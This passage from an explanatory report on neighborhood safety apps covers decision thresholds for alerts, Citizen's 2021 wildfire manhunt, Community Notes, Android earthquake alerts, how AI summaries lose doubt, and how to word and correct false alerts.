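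The threshold is then 10 percent for the 1,000 people nearby and 67 percent for the other 15,000. At 23 percent, the service should alert only those nearby. If it treated all 16,000 as one audience, the average value of a warning would be about 1.03 and the threshold 49 percent, so even the people next to the gunfire would get no alert.

The service should alert the people who could do something useful with the warning, and for some dangers they may not be the closest. Smoke and gas spread downwind, floods follow low ground, and a crash matters most to drivers heading towards it.

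### A ladder of actions

A service can do several things with a claim besides sending a push notification or deleting it. The thresholds in this table are illustrative starting points, and a company should replace them with figures based on its own costs. They apply to claims that don't identify anyone.

| Action | Who sees the claim | Urgent and severe danger | Minor or past event |
|---|---|---|---|
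| Hold | Nobody | Under 1% | Under 20% |
| Send to a reviewer | One member of staff | 1% | 20% |
| Show on a map | Users who open the app | 5% | 50% |
| Include in a digest | Subscribers, the next day | 90% | 90% |
| Push to nearby users | About 1,000 people | 10% | Never |
| Push widely | About 16,000 people | 67% | Never |

In the gunshot example, the system sends the first post to a reviewer. After the witness's report, it adds a map pin and sends a push notification to nearby users. The responders' confirmation justifies notifying users more widely. The threshold for sending a claim to a reviewer is low so that a person has already heard the recording by the time the claim is strong enough to send to users.

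The more severe an incident is, the more harm a missed alert does, but only if the warning is also urgent. A burglary discovered in the morning may be serious, but a push notification won't help anyone avoid it. The standard for adding a report to the map is lower than for sending a push notification because a pin is easier to reverse. The service can remove it before most users have seen it, whereas a notification stays on lock screens and in screenshots.

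Reports need the strongest confirmation to appear in the digest, even though it seems the least alarming way to publish them. People read the digest the next day, too late to escape a danger, so the service loses nothing by checking reports overnight. A digest full of unconfirmed claims would give readers a false picture of their neighborhood.

A claim that could identify someone doesn't belong in the table. The service should remove identifying details, such as names, faces, license plates, house numbers and descriptions that fit only one person on the street, and judge the rest of the claim on its own.

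American law sets similar tests for the emergency alerts that officials send to phones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an "imminent threat" alert must concern an extreme or severe threat to life or property that requires people to act now or within the hour. The event must also have been observed or be more than 50 percent likely. An AMBER Alert about an abducted child must come from a local government official, according to the rule's text on FindLaw. Setting the threshold at 50 percent amounts to treating a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful. That is reasonable for an alert that sounds on phones across a whole county, but too strict for a quieter alert to the people closest to possible gunfire.

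### Whether to wait ten minutes

A service can also wait for better evidence. In the gunshot example, suppose the estimated probability of a shooting is 23 percent and responders will reach the scene in ten minutes. They would confirm 90 percent of real shootings and wrongly confirm 1.8 percent of false reports, which gives the likelihood ratio of 50 used earlier. The estimate would rise to 94 percent if they confirm the shooting and fall to 3 percent if they don't, in which case the service can drop the alert.

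Waiting has three possible costs, with F = 1 and M = 9 as before:

1. The shooting is real and the responders confirm it, but the warning is late. This costs 0.23 × 0.9 × 9, or 1.87, multiplied by the share of the warning's value that the delay destroys.
2. The shooting is real and the responders fail to confirm it. This costs 0.23 × 0.1 × 9, or 0.21.
3. There was no shooting, but the responders wrongly confirm one. This costs 0.77 × 0.018 × 1, or 0.01.

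The table compares the total with the cost of acting at once.

| Choice at 23% | If ten minutes destroy 70% of the value | If ten minutes destroy 5% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wait for the responders | 1.53 | 0.32 |
| Never alert | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Waiting is better if it reduces the warning's value by less than about 29 percent. Most of the danger from a gunman comes in the first few minutes, so the service should alert people nearby at once. But if someone reports at midnight that a pond may be poisonous to dogs, a warning sent ten minutes later will be just as useful.

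Waiting helps only if new evidence is coming. If the police encrypt their radio and nobody has called the dispatcher, the service may have no more evidence after ten minutes than it had before. When it decides to wait, it should set a deadline and name the evidence it is waiting for.

### Citizen's wildfire manhunt

Citizen's 2021 search for an arsonist is the clearest argument for holding accusations to a separate standard. On the night of May 14, a wildfire started in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles. It forced about 1,000 people from their homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arson suspect arrested in Pacific Palisades fire* (2021). A police helicopter pilot had seen someone setting fires, but officers on the ground couldn't find the person through the smoke and brush.

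Citizen broadcast a man's name and photo live on its app and offered $10,000 for information leading to his arrest. Chief executive Andrew Frame raised the reward to $20,000 and then $30,000, according to internal messages quoted in Vice's *FIND THIS FUCK*. One notification about the search went to 848,816 users in Los Angeles, and the manhunt lasted nearly seven hours.

Sheriff's deputies briefly detained the man in the photo around midnight and let him go. Police arrested a different man on Sunday, after the helicopter pilot identified him as the person who had been lighting fires.

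Citizen's host had told viewers, "While it's not official, so many people have thrown out this guy's name." The number of people was weak evidence. Citizen told Vice that the information came from a police sergeant at the scene, followed by emails from residents whom police officers had approached. If the residents became suspicious of the man because officers had asked about him, their emails did not independently confirm the sergeant's tip.

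The fire was real and probably arson, but Citizen was wrong about who started it. A system that calculated a single probability for the whole incident would have given the name the same high score as the fire, so each claim needs its own estimate. Even if the sergeant's tip was as likely to be right as wrong, Citizen would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach a 99 percent threshold.

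Broadcasting the name also had little benefit. The police were already looking for the arsonist, so Citizen could have passed every tip to them without telling anyone else. This is why M is so small for an accusation. The reward made F larger because it gave thousands of strangers a reason to go after the man without making him any more likely to be guilty.

Citizen already had rules that should have prevented this. During the broadcast, an employee pointed out in a company chat that the app's terms banned information that could identify people involved in an incident. Nobody responded. According to notes from a later staff meeting, Frame said he "overrode" company policy. He had told staff during the search that going after "bad guys" would make signups "skyrocket." If a company counts new users as a benefit of an alert, almost any alert will seem worth sending. The software should therefore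 block names until someone with no stake in the app's growth approves them.

Citizen publicly apologized and called the search a mistake, although Frame told staff it was a "massive net win." The search also damaged the company's relationship with the police, a source it needed. Police in West Los Angeles had been telling Citizen how incidents ended so that it could update worried users. Vice's *LAPD Emails Reveal Fallout of Citizen's Botched Manhunt* (2022) reports that after the manhunt, a lieutenant in the police department's media relations division wrote that his section would not work with the app.

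A 99 percent bar is also very hard to verify. A company would need about 300 past accusations with no mistakes to be reasonably sure its error rate was below 1 percent, and no company should collect that many just to test its software. In practice, a summarizer should never identify a suspect from neighbors' reports, however high its estimate. It can repeat an official request for help in finding someone, once a person has checked that the request is genuine.

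### Whether people stop listening

False alarms may also make people ignore later alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings, because about three out of four in the United States are false alarms. If the average warning has a 25 percent chance of being right, forecasters must be willing to issue warnings at even lower odds, so in effect they treat a miss as more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

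The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

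Later studies have mostly found a weaker effect or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to county records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took shelter or other protective action, and it didn't match how common residents thought false alarms were. People who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to protect themselves.

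Both kinds of study have weaknesses. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are better evidence than people's memories of what they did, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the analysis missed. The survey included few people with experience of reliable warnings to compare with the rest. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, and the average false-alarm ratio was close to 88 percent.

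Researchers disagree about what some earlier results mean. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) cites it as evidence for one.

Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues ran a randomized experiment online, which avoided the problem of comparing different places. Participants in Britain played ten rounds, each representing a season. In every round they saw a forecast of extreme weather and decided how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection. Some participants received accurate forecasts, some received forecasts whose warnings were false about 57 percent of the time, and others received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons.

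In the experiment, people who had seen many false alarms spent less on protection after a warning. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. People still spent more when the stated risk was higher, even after a run of bad forecasts. Those who had experienced many misses spent more on protection whether or not they received a warning. The stakes were points instead of real danger, but the results suggest that stating the probability honestly can do more to keep people's attention than modestly reducing false alarms.

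App users can also turn notifications off, which makes alert fatigue easy to measure and include in the formula. Suppose each false alarm leads one user in 1,000 to do this, and each of them then misses ten real warnings, worth 9 each, over the following years. That adds 0.09 to the average harm of a false alarm and raises the threshold for alerting from 10 to 10.8 percent. If one user in 100 turns notifications off, the threshold rises to 17 percent.

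Accurate alerts can wear people out too. CrimeRadar's alerts about nosebleeds may all be correct, but a user who silences the app because of them will miss the next wildfire alert. In the messages that Vice obtained, Frame admitted that Citizen sent "so many dumb notifs." A weekly limit on notifications to each user, with an exception for threats to life, would force a service to save them for the claims that matter most.

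### How Community Notes sets its bar

X's Community Notes bases its threshold on agreement rather than on the probability that an event happened. Volunteers rate notes that others propose, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main calculation. The system predicts each rating from four parts:

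predicted rating = overall average + the rater's generosity + the note's helpfulness + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's viewpoint)

If only one political side likes a note, shared viewpoint accounts for most of the support, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score must be at least 0.40, and the note's viewpoint must be less than 0.5 from neutral.

The system also requires a higher average rating when a note has few ratings. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero, so a note with k real ratings needs an average helpfulness of 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), after adjusting for its raters' generosity and viewpoints. The required average is 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred.

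Agreement on Community Notes is slow. Only about 9 percent of notes are shown, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. An earlier analysis, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), put the median wait for a post's first helpful note at 15.3 hours. Even notes that meet this strict bar may not stay up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that of the 43,782 notes X displayed, 30.2 percent later disappeared.

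Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes that met every condition except the helpfulness score had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44 percent got no more usable ratings after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind several notes X has already shown. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating is added. When he applied the rule to past data, it would have published 35,945 extra notes, which raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen. An alert service could usefully copy the second test by checking, before it sends an alert, whether the alert would still qualify if one of the reports behind it turned out to be false.

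Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, although only people can rate notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labor a few months earlier. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes per day has since risen by 86 percent. One AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs, produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026.

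An AI writer has to pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes before people rate its work. One test requires at least 95 percent of the notes to contain working links. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. A safety app could limit its summarizer in a similar way, allowing more push notifications about a type of event only after earlier ones have proved accurate.

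The bar itself would work badly for urgent alerts. A note needs about ten ratings, and by the time ten neighbors had rated a report of gunfire, the danger would probably be over. More importantly, raters judge whether a note is helpful, and they can't tell from home whether someone fired a gun. People of all political views in Seattle could have agreed about the windshields and still been wrong. Agreement between people who usually disagree is more useful for slower disputes, such as whether a park has become dangerous.

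### How Android decides to warn of an earthquake

Google's earthquake alert system, by contrast, has to act very quickly. Android phones contain an accelerometer, the sensor that detects when someone turns the screen sideways. When a phone lying still senses the first, faster wave of an earthquake, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's server. The server looks for the same pattern from many phones before it estimates the earthquake's size and position (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). It then tries to warn people before the slower, more damaging wave arrives.

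Google sends alerts only for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, and the type of alert depends on the shaking expected. "Be Aware" warns of weak or light shaking. "Take Action" takes over the whole screen and plays a loud sound, and it goes only to people who can expect moderate to extreme shaking and may need to take cover.

*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android's alert system detected the shaking from a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025 in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, and the precision was 99 percent. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Ars Technica, 2025) mentions only a handful of false alarms in the system's first few years, when it detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month.

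Phones that detect earthquakes provide the kind of evidence a crowd should. They measure something physical, they aren't influenced by one another's reports, and phones in different towns seldom shake at the same moment for unrelated reasons. Reports from neighbors who hear a bang have none of these advantages. An earthquake alert also doesn't accuse anyone, so a false one does little harm. In Google's survey, 79 percent of people who received an alert but felt no shaking called it very helpful. However, most of them had been warned of a real earthquake, and people who answer a survey inside an alert may like alerts more than others do.

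A system that knows exactly what happened can still misjudge whom to alert. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, found that even when a system has an earthquake's magnitude and location right, some people will get the wrong warning because shaking varies so much from place to place. Missed alerts are more common than false ones. A crime app has the same problem, since a confirmed shooting may endanger people on only one side of a building.

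Minson and colleagues also developed a way to score a whole warning system, which *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of the field, sets out as a formula:

share of losses prevented = (1 − (f + 1)/r) ÷ (m + 1)

Here f is the number of false alerts for each correct one, and m is the number of misses for each correct one. Users' tolerance for false alerts, r, is the damage a warning can prevent divided by the cost of acting on it. If r is 10, the system does more good than harm only if it sends fewer than nine false alerts for each correct one. More than 10 percent of its alerts must therefore be correct, which is the same threshold as before.

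With three false alerts and one miss for each correct alert, the system prevents 30 percent of losses. Suppose the company lowers its alert threshold, which halves the misses to 0.5 for each correct alert but raises the false alerts to five. The system then catches more real events but prevents only 27 percent of losses, which leaves users slightly worse off.

### Publishing early or waiting for confirmation

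The argument for publishing early is that people can protect themselves before a report is confirmed. A family that smells smoke and sees an unconfirmed fire on the map can start packing. If the report is wrong, they lose half an hour.

The history of volcano warnings, like the late warnings in the 2025 Los Angeles fires, gives this argument some support. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later observers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified although no eruption followed, while people still criticize the failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. The paper also suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead of a prediction of an eruption. A warning of raised risk isn't necessarily wrong if nothing happens.

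In *Co-designing drug alerts for health and community workers*, an Australian study of warnings about dangerous drugs, 77 percent of the workers surveyed wanted an alert as soon as the information was available. But participants in the study's workshops worried that too many alerts would make urgent ones easier to ignore.

The argument for waiting is that an "unverified" label can be cut off on a lock screen or left out of a copied post. Citizen's host did say that the accusation wasn't official, but then offered $30,000 for the man. Careful wording matters, but it couldn't have made that broadcast safe.

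A service can't count on correcting a false accusation later. Research that Laprevotte cites found that Community Notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. The correction would have to reach nearly everyone who saw the accusation, including people who never opened the app.

In the formula, an "unconfirmed" label helps only if it lowers F, and it lowers F far more for a report of smoke than for a report that names a suspect. A reader can check for smoke by looking out of the window, which takes seconds and may settle the matter, but has no way to check whether a stranger is an arsonist. Early publication therefore suits urgent dangers that people can avoid easily and that don't involve an accusation.

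| Claim | When to publish |
|---|---|
| Wildfire, flood, gas leak or fallen power line | Early, with a label, starting with the people closest to it |
| Possible gunfire | Early for people nearby if it clears 10%, after confirmation for everyone else |
| Theft or break-in that is already over | After confirmation, on the map or in a digest |
| Missing child | After the police or another responsible agency confirms it, then widely and at once |
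| Rumor that blames a group of residents | Not as an alert, however many people repeat it |
| Name, photo or recognizable description of a suspect | Only when officials have asked the public for help and a reviewer has checked the request |

Possible gunfire is the hardest of these cases, and reasonable people could require stronger evidence before sending an alert. In a town where most bangs are fireworks, many residents might prefer one late alert to three or four false ones. A service could let users choose between early and confirmed alerts, except when an alert accuses someone, because users can't accept the risk of a false accusation on behalf of the person in the photo.

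One post may also contain claims from several rows. If a resident writes that there is smoke behind the school and that a man with a backpack started it, the service can send an alert about the smoke to nearby phones within a minute and pass the claim about the man to the fire department.

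## Wording an uncertain claim and correcting a false one

A service that alerts people to an unconfirmed event has to state the uncertainty in a few words that remain visible on a lock screen and in a screenshot. If the event turns out not to have happened, the service has to tell the people it frightened.

### How a summary loses doubt

Doubt can disappear from a report without anyone adding a false word. In this invented example, a caller isn't sure what she heard.

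| Stage | Wording | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | "I think I heard shots, maybe, over by the park" | Nothing yet |
| Dispatcher | "Caller reports possible shots near the park" | That she only heard them |
| AI summary | "Police respond to shots fired near the park" | The caller, and the word "possible" |
| Notification | "Shots fired near park" | That police are still on their way |

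The AI summary, "Police respond to shots fired," presents the shots as fact. The error is easy to miss because police are responding. The summary also leaves out the caller, who was unsure, and mentions only the police, who have seen nothing. Adding "a report of" before "shots fired" would show that the shots are unconfirmed.

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, use the term "claim laundering" for changes such as turning "police said" into plain fact. They had three small AI models shorten about 2,000 news articles to just over half their length, and the two models that hadn't written a given summary judged it. On average, the judges found claim laundering in 44.9 percent of the summaries. The standard deviation between judges was 24.5 points, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A push notification is far shorter than these summaries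 and has even less room for attribution.

The same models also retold the articles as vivid stories, each from an assigned narrator's point of view. They left the person responsible for a harmful act out of 8.3 percent of the stories, compared with 1.4 percent of the summaries. In one story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault," although the article had accused a man of rape. A check for contradictions would miss this omission because the sentence doesn't contradict the article. A builder should therefore ask a summarizer for plain text, never vivid or engaging text.

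In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested how well models preserve doubt in medical records, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. In 1,200 documents, they marked 9,184 phrases that showed how certain the writer was. Three models then summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients. When a model kept a finding, it kept the original level of certainty 34 to 46 percent of the time. It turned the finding into a definite statement 38 to 45 percent of the time and added doubt about 2 percent of the time or less. More than a third of the marked phrases were firm negatives such as "no evidence of," so in some of these errors the model may have dropped a negation rather than an expression of doubt.

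The plain-language versions were less faithful than the summaries for clinicians. This is a bad sign for alerts, which are also written in plain language for people who can't check the evidence. A standard text-similarity measure scored the models' output at around 82 percent throughout, so a company that relied on it would have missed the problem.

Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped, but the best result was only 63 percent. When Du and colleagues asked one model directly how certain a phrase was, it was right 78 percent of the time, so it could often recognize uncertainty that it left out when writing.

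A general request for accuracy may do more harm than good. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the research they described. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in experts' summaries. For example, if 40 percent of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, about 76 percent of the AI summaries would. The Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

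These results carry over to safety alerts only in part. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions became broader, not whether words like "may" disappeared, and many of the broader conclusions still contained such words. The models they tested are also old now. But two of the changes they counted could easily happen in an alert. A shift from past to present tense could turn "a man had a knife at 9:15" into "man with knife on Elm Street." A shift from description to advice could add "avoid the area" when no official has advised it. A service can guard against these changes by giving the time in every alert and using only safety advice that a person has written in advance.

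Spoken doubt may be especially easy to lose when a report is summarized. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summarizing Japanese YouTube videos removed many conversational signs of doubt and added a smaller number of formal ones. A summary of a frightened caller's report could likewise drop "I don't know, it sounded like" or replace it with "reportedly", which sounds more official than the caller did. Models are also less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious, according to research cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026).

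Larger models may do better than the small ones in these tests, but AI products in everyday use have had similar problems. Journalists in a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent (EBU, 2025).

The safest way to preserve doubt is to have ordinary software add the attribution instead of relying on the model. If the system has recorded who made a claim and how they know, the software can begin the sentence with a fixed phrase such as "A caller told 911 that", and the model writes only the rest. A second model can then compare the draft with the source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides questions for this comparison, including whether a summary leaves out words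 like "may" or presents a tentative claim as certain. If the second model finds either problem, the software should hold the draft.

### One bad alert, rewritten

The Alder Street alert read, "Shots fired near Alder and Fifth. Man in gray hoodie seen fleeing." Given the evidence in that case, the service should not have sent a notification at all, because the chance of gunfire was still only about 3 percent. But suppose the woman had posted at 9:17, two minutes after the bangs, and a second 911 caller had reported seeing a gun. With a likelihood ratio of 10, that call would raise the estimate to about 24 percent, which is enough to warn people within a quarter of a mile. The service could then send them this:

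> Unconfirmed: possible gunshots behind the laundromat at Alder and Fifth, about 9:15 p.m. Two people heard loud bangs, which may have been fireworks. A third person told 911 that they saw a gun. Police are on their way but have not confirmed a shooting. We have no reports of injuries. If you are nearby, stay indoors and away from windows. Sent at 9:20 p.m. Next update by 9:35 p.m., even if we have nothing new. AI wrote this alert from one resident's post and police radio traffic about two 911 calls. Tap to hear the radio.

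Many people will see only the first line of the notification, so it has to include the doubt, the place and the time of the event. The time lets someone who sees the notification later tell that it is old.

The alert mentions three people because three people separately heard or saw something. It leaves out the neighbor who had only read the woman's post. It also leaves out the man in the hoodie, because nobody connected him with the bangs.

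Giving a time for the next update keeps readers from taking silence as confirmation. The service has to post that update on time even when it has learned nothing. At 9:35 it could write, "Still unconfirmed. Police have arrived and are searching the area." If it never finds out what happened, it should close the alert as unconfirmed rather than let it expire without notice.

This text takes longer to read than the original alert, and some frightened people won't finish it. They will still have read the word "unconfirmed," which the original didn't contain.

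### Whether readers trust an uncertain alert

A company may worry that readers will trust it less if it admits doubt. Research on official statistics suggests that trust falls only slightly if the company is specific about what it doesn't know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

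In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower." Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 3.51 with the vague statement. That statement also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but a second experiment didn't find this effect.

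*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from a larger study of COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Across the studies described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

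A shooting either happened or didn't, so an alert can't give a range. The closest equivalent is to describe the evidence, such as "two people heard bangs, and police have not arrived yet," instead of writing that "details may change." These experiments didn't test people reading about possible gunfire on their own street, so a company would need to test this wording with real alerts. The company should want readers to doubt a claim that has only a 24 percent chance of being true, but it needs to keep their trust in the service.

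Van der Bles and colleagues also varied the amount of uncertainty, by changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" and by widening or narrowing the range. This didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to people. Readers may notice doubt without noticing how much there is, so a service shouldn't expect them to distinguish carefully between "possible," "probable" and "likely."

Words like "likely" are a problem because people interpret them in considerably different ways, according to earlier research that van der Bles and colleagues cite. If the company writes "likely gunshots" to mean a 70 percent chance, one resident might take it to mean 55 percent and walk to the store anyway, while another takes it to mean 95 percent and hides in the bathroom.

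A service that has kept good records of how its past alerts turned out could also give a number, such as "About one in four alerts like this prove to be real." Readers can understand such a number, and an outsider with access to the records can check it. A service without such records should give only the evidence. It should not publish the model's own confidence. When Douglas and colleagues asked a model how sure it was of its ratings of earthquake posts, a large share of its answers were 100 percent.

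### Labels and CrimeRadar's disclaimer

Labeling only the doubtful alerts can make the others seem more reliable than they are. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Readers who see a warning on one headline may assume that headlines without warnings have been checked. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which warnings on obviously false headlines seemed to make other false headlines more believable. Similarly, if an app marked only its shooting alerts as unconfirmed, users might assume someone had confirmed its fire alerts. The experiments tested news headlines, not safety alerts, so the effect could be smaller or larger on an app.

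The simplest remedy is to give every alert a status from a short list, such as "unconfirmed," "confirmed by responders," "corrected" and "closed without confirmation."

CrimeRadar avoids the implied truth effect because its disclaimer covers all its alerts. According to Firehouse, the disclaimer reads, "Not official report. AI-generated from public dispatch audio. Verify with official sources." The company calls it "a core feature since day one" and describes it as a constant reminder that dispatch calls are unconfirmed. Casey Fiesler, who researches AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks such systems need very strong disclaimers because people often believe that machines are more accurate than humans.

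But the disclaimer appears only after a user opens the alert, so people who read only the notification don't see it, and a screenshot of the notification won't include it. Because the wording is always the same, people soon stop reading it, and they can't use it to tell a caller's guess from a fire captain's description of a fire the captain can see.

The disclaimer "Verify with official sources" also leaves the checking to the reader. The advice is reasonable, but at 9:20 on Alder Street the only official source to consult is a busy dispatcher. It would be more useful to write that police have not arrived yet and that the next update will come at 9:35.

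Apple took an approach similar to CrimeRadar's in January 2025. When it suspended AI summaries of news, it added a warning to its remaining notification summaries that the feature was still in development and could make mistakes, Straight Arrow News reported. The warning is honest, but it doesn't help a reader work out which summary is wrong.

CrimeRadar could easily put "Unconfirmed" at the start of the notification. This would help people who never open the alert, though it might not keep them skeptical for long. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, found that the warnings helped only briefly. The study used only three fake stories and may have had too few participants to detect a small difference between showing a warning before a story and showing it with the story. If a warning's effect does fade within days, a false alert also needs a correction.

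### Why deleting an alert is not enough

Nextdoor and CrimeRadar say they remove posts when someone identifies an inaccuracy, according to the Colorado Hometown Weekly article that Firehouse republished. Dionne Waugh, a spokesperson for the Boulder police, objected that removing a post doesn't make clear whether anything happened. Someone who sees an alert about an active shooter at lunchtime and can't find it that evening might conclude that it was false, that the police caught the gunman, or that the app has a glitch.

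Deleting a false claim keeps new readers from seeing it but doesn't inform people who already have. On April 10, 2026, the CrimeRadar app falsely reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School in Missouri because its software mistook "show me out at," a phrase officers use to report where they are, for "shooting at." Users flagged the alert, and CrimeRadar said in a statement quoted by Audacy that its system then "corrected it and prevented further distribution." That spared people who hadn't received the alert yet. But parents who already had it needed a message that their children were safe, and the company's statement doesn't mention sending one. The sheriff's office message about the mistake is dated April 16, six days after the alert.

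Even people who receive a correction may keep relying on the false claim when they think about the event, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Connor Desai and Reimers studied this effect in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), using posts from an invented news outlet about a warehouse fire. The 365 participants read 12 messages, which suggested that oil paint and gas cylinders had caused the fire. One group never saw a correction. The others learned that the claim was false, and some also learned that it had been a mistake or a lie. Everyone then answered questions such as what had probably caused the fire.

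People who saw a correction mentioned the paint and gas less often than those who didn't, so even a plain correction is worth sending. Explaining that the claim had been a mistake or a lie made no measurable difference. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, also found no benefit from the explanation.

A correction works better if it tells people what really happened instead of only saying that the claim was false. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* cites two meta-analyses that support this. One theory is that a bare retraction leaves a gap in the story, and people would rather keep a false explanation than have none. Residents told only that there was no shooting would still wonder what the bangs were, so a better correction would add that they were fireworks. Even a correction with a new explanation rarely removes all the influence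 of the false claim, which is another reason to take care before sending an alert.

The evidence is mixed on whether a retracted accusation continues to affect what people think of the accused. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, this may happen only when the accusation fits with other information about the person. A man in Park Rapids, Minnesota, says CrimeRadar turned an "officer assist" call involving him into a "sex crime." He says he had shouted at a relative's 8-year-old stepson to get him out of the water at a park, according to Ground News. A neighbor who saw him shouting and then read the alert could easily have connected the two, and a later correction might not have fully undone that impression.

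### How to correct an alert

A service can correct a false alert in five steps:

1. Stop sending the alert at once, and mark it as wrong wherever it still appears in the app.
2. Send the correction to everyone who received the alert, in the same form. If the alert was a push notification with a sound, the correction should be too. If it was only a pin on the map, a correction on the map is enough.
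3. Begin with what happened, and mention the false claim only once.
4. Give the reason for the error in a sentence, if the service knows it.
5. Keep a lasting public record of the alert and the correction.

To send a correction to everyone who received the alert, the service needs a list of recipients. If it only posted the correction in the app, and one in 20 of the 16,000 people who received the Alder Street alert opened the app again that night, 15,200 would not see the correction that night. A correction should go out even if it is late, because people may still be avoiding the street or worrying about the school.

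A correction has to mention the false claim so that readers know which claim was wrong, but repeating a claim makes it more believable. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that people rate headlines they have seen several times as more accurate than headlines they have seen once, whether or not they are true. The effect disappeared when people had been shown the headlines for the first time and judged then whether they were true. Someone who glances at a phone while cooking probably doesn't make that judgment.

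A correction should explain what caused the error, even though Connor Desai and Reimers found that such explanations don't change what people believe. If CrimeRadar explains that it misheard "show me out at," other towns can watch for the same mistake, and anyone can later check whether the company fixed it. But the service shouldn't delay a correction while it investigates the cause. Parents need to know within minutes that there is no gunman, but can wait until the next day to learn why the software reported one.

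In the changed version of the Alder Street case, suppose police find the burnt firework tubes at 9:40 and learn that the second caller had seen someone holding one. The service could send this:

> Correction: There were fireworks, not gunshots, behind the laundromat at Alder and Fifth. Police found burnt firework tubes there at 9:40 p.m. They found no one injured and are not looking for anyone. Our 9:20 p.m. alert was wrong. One caller had seen a person holding a firework tube. You can tap to see both messages.

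When the service doesn't know what caused a false report, it should give only what it does know, such as "Police searched the area and found no sign of a shooting." It shouldn't guess that people heard fireworks just to complete the story, because it might then have to issue a second correction.

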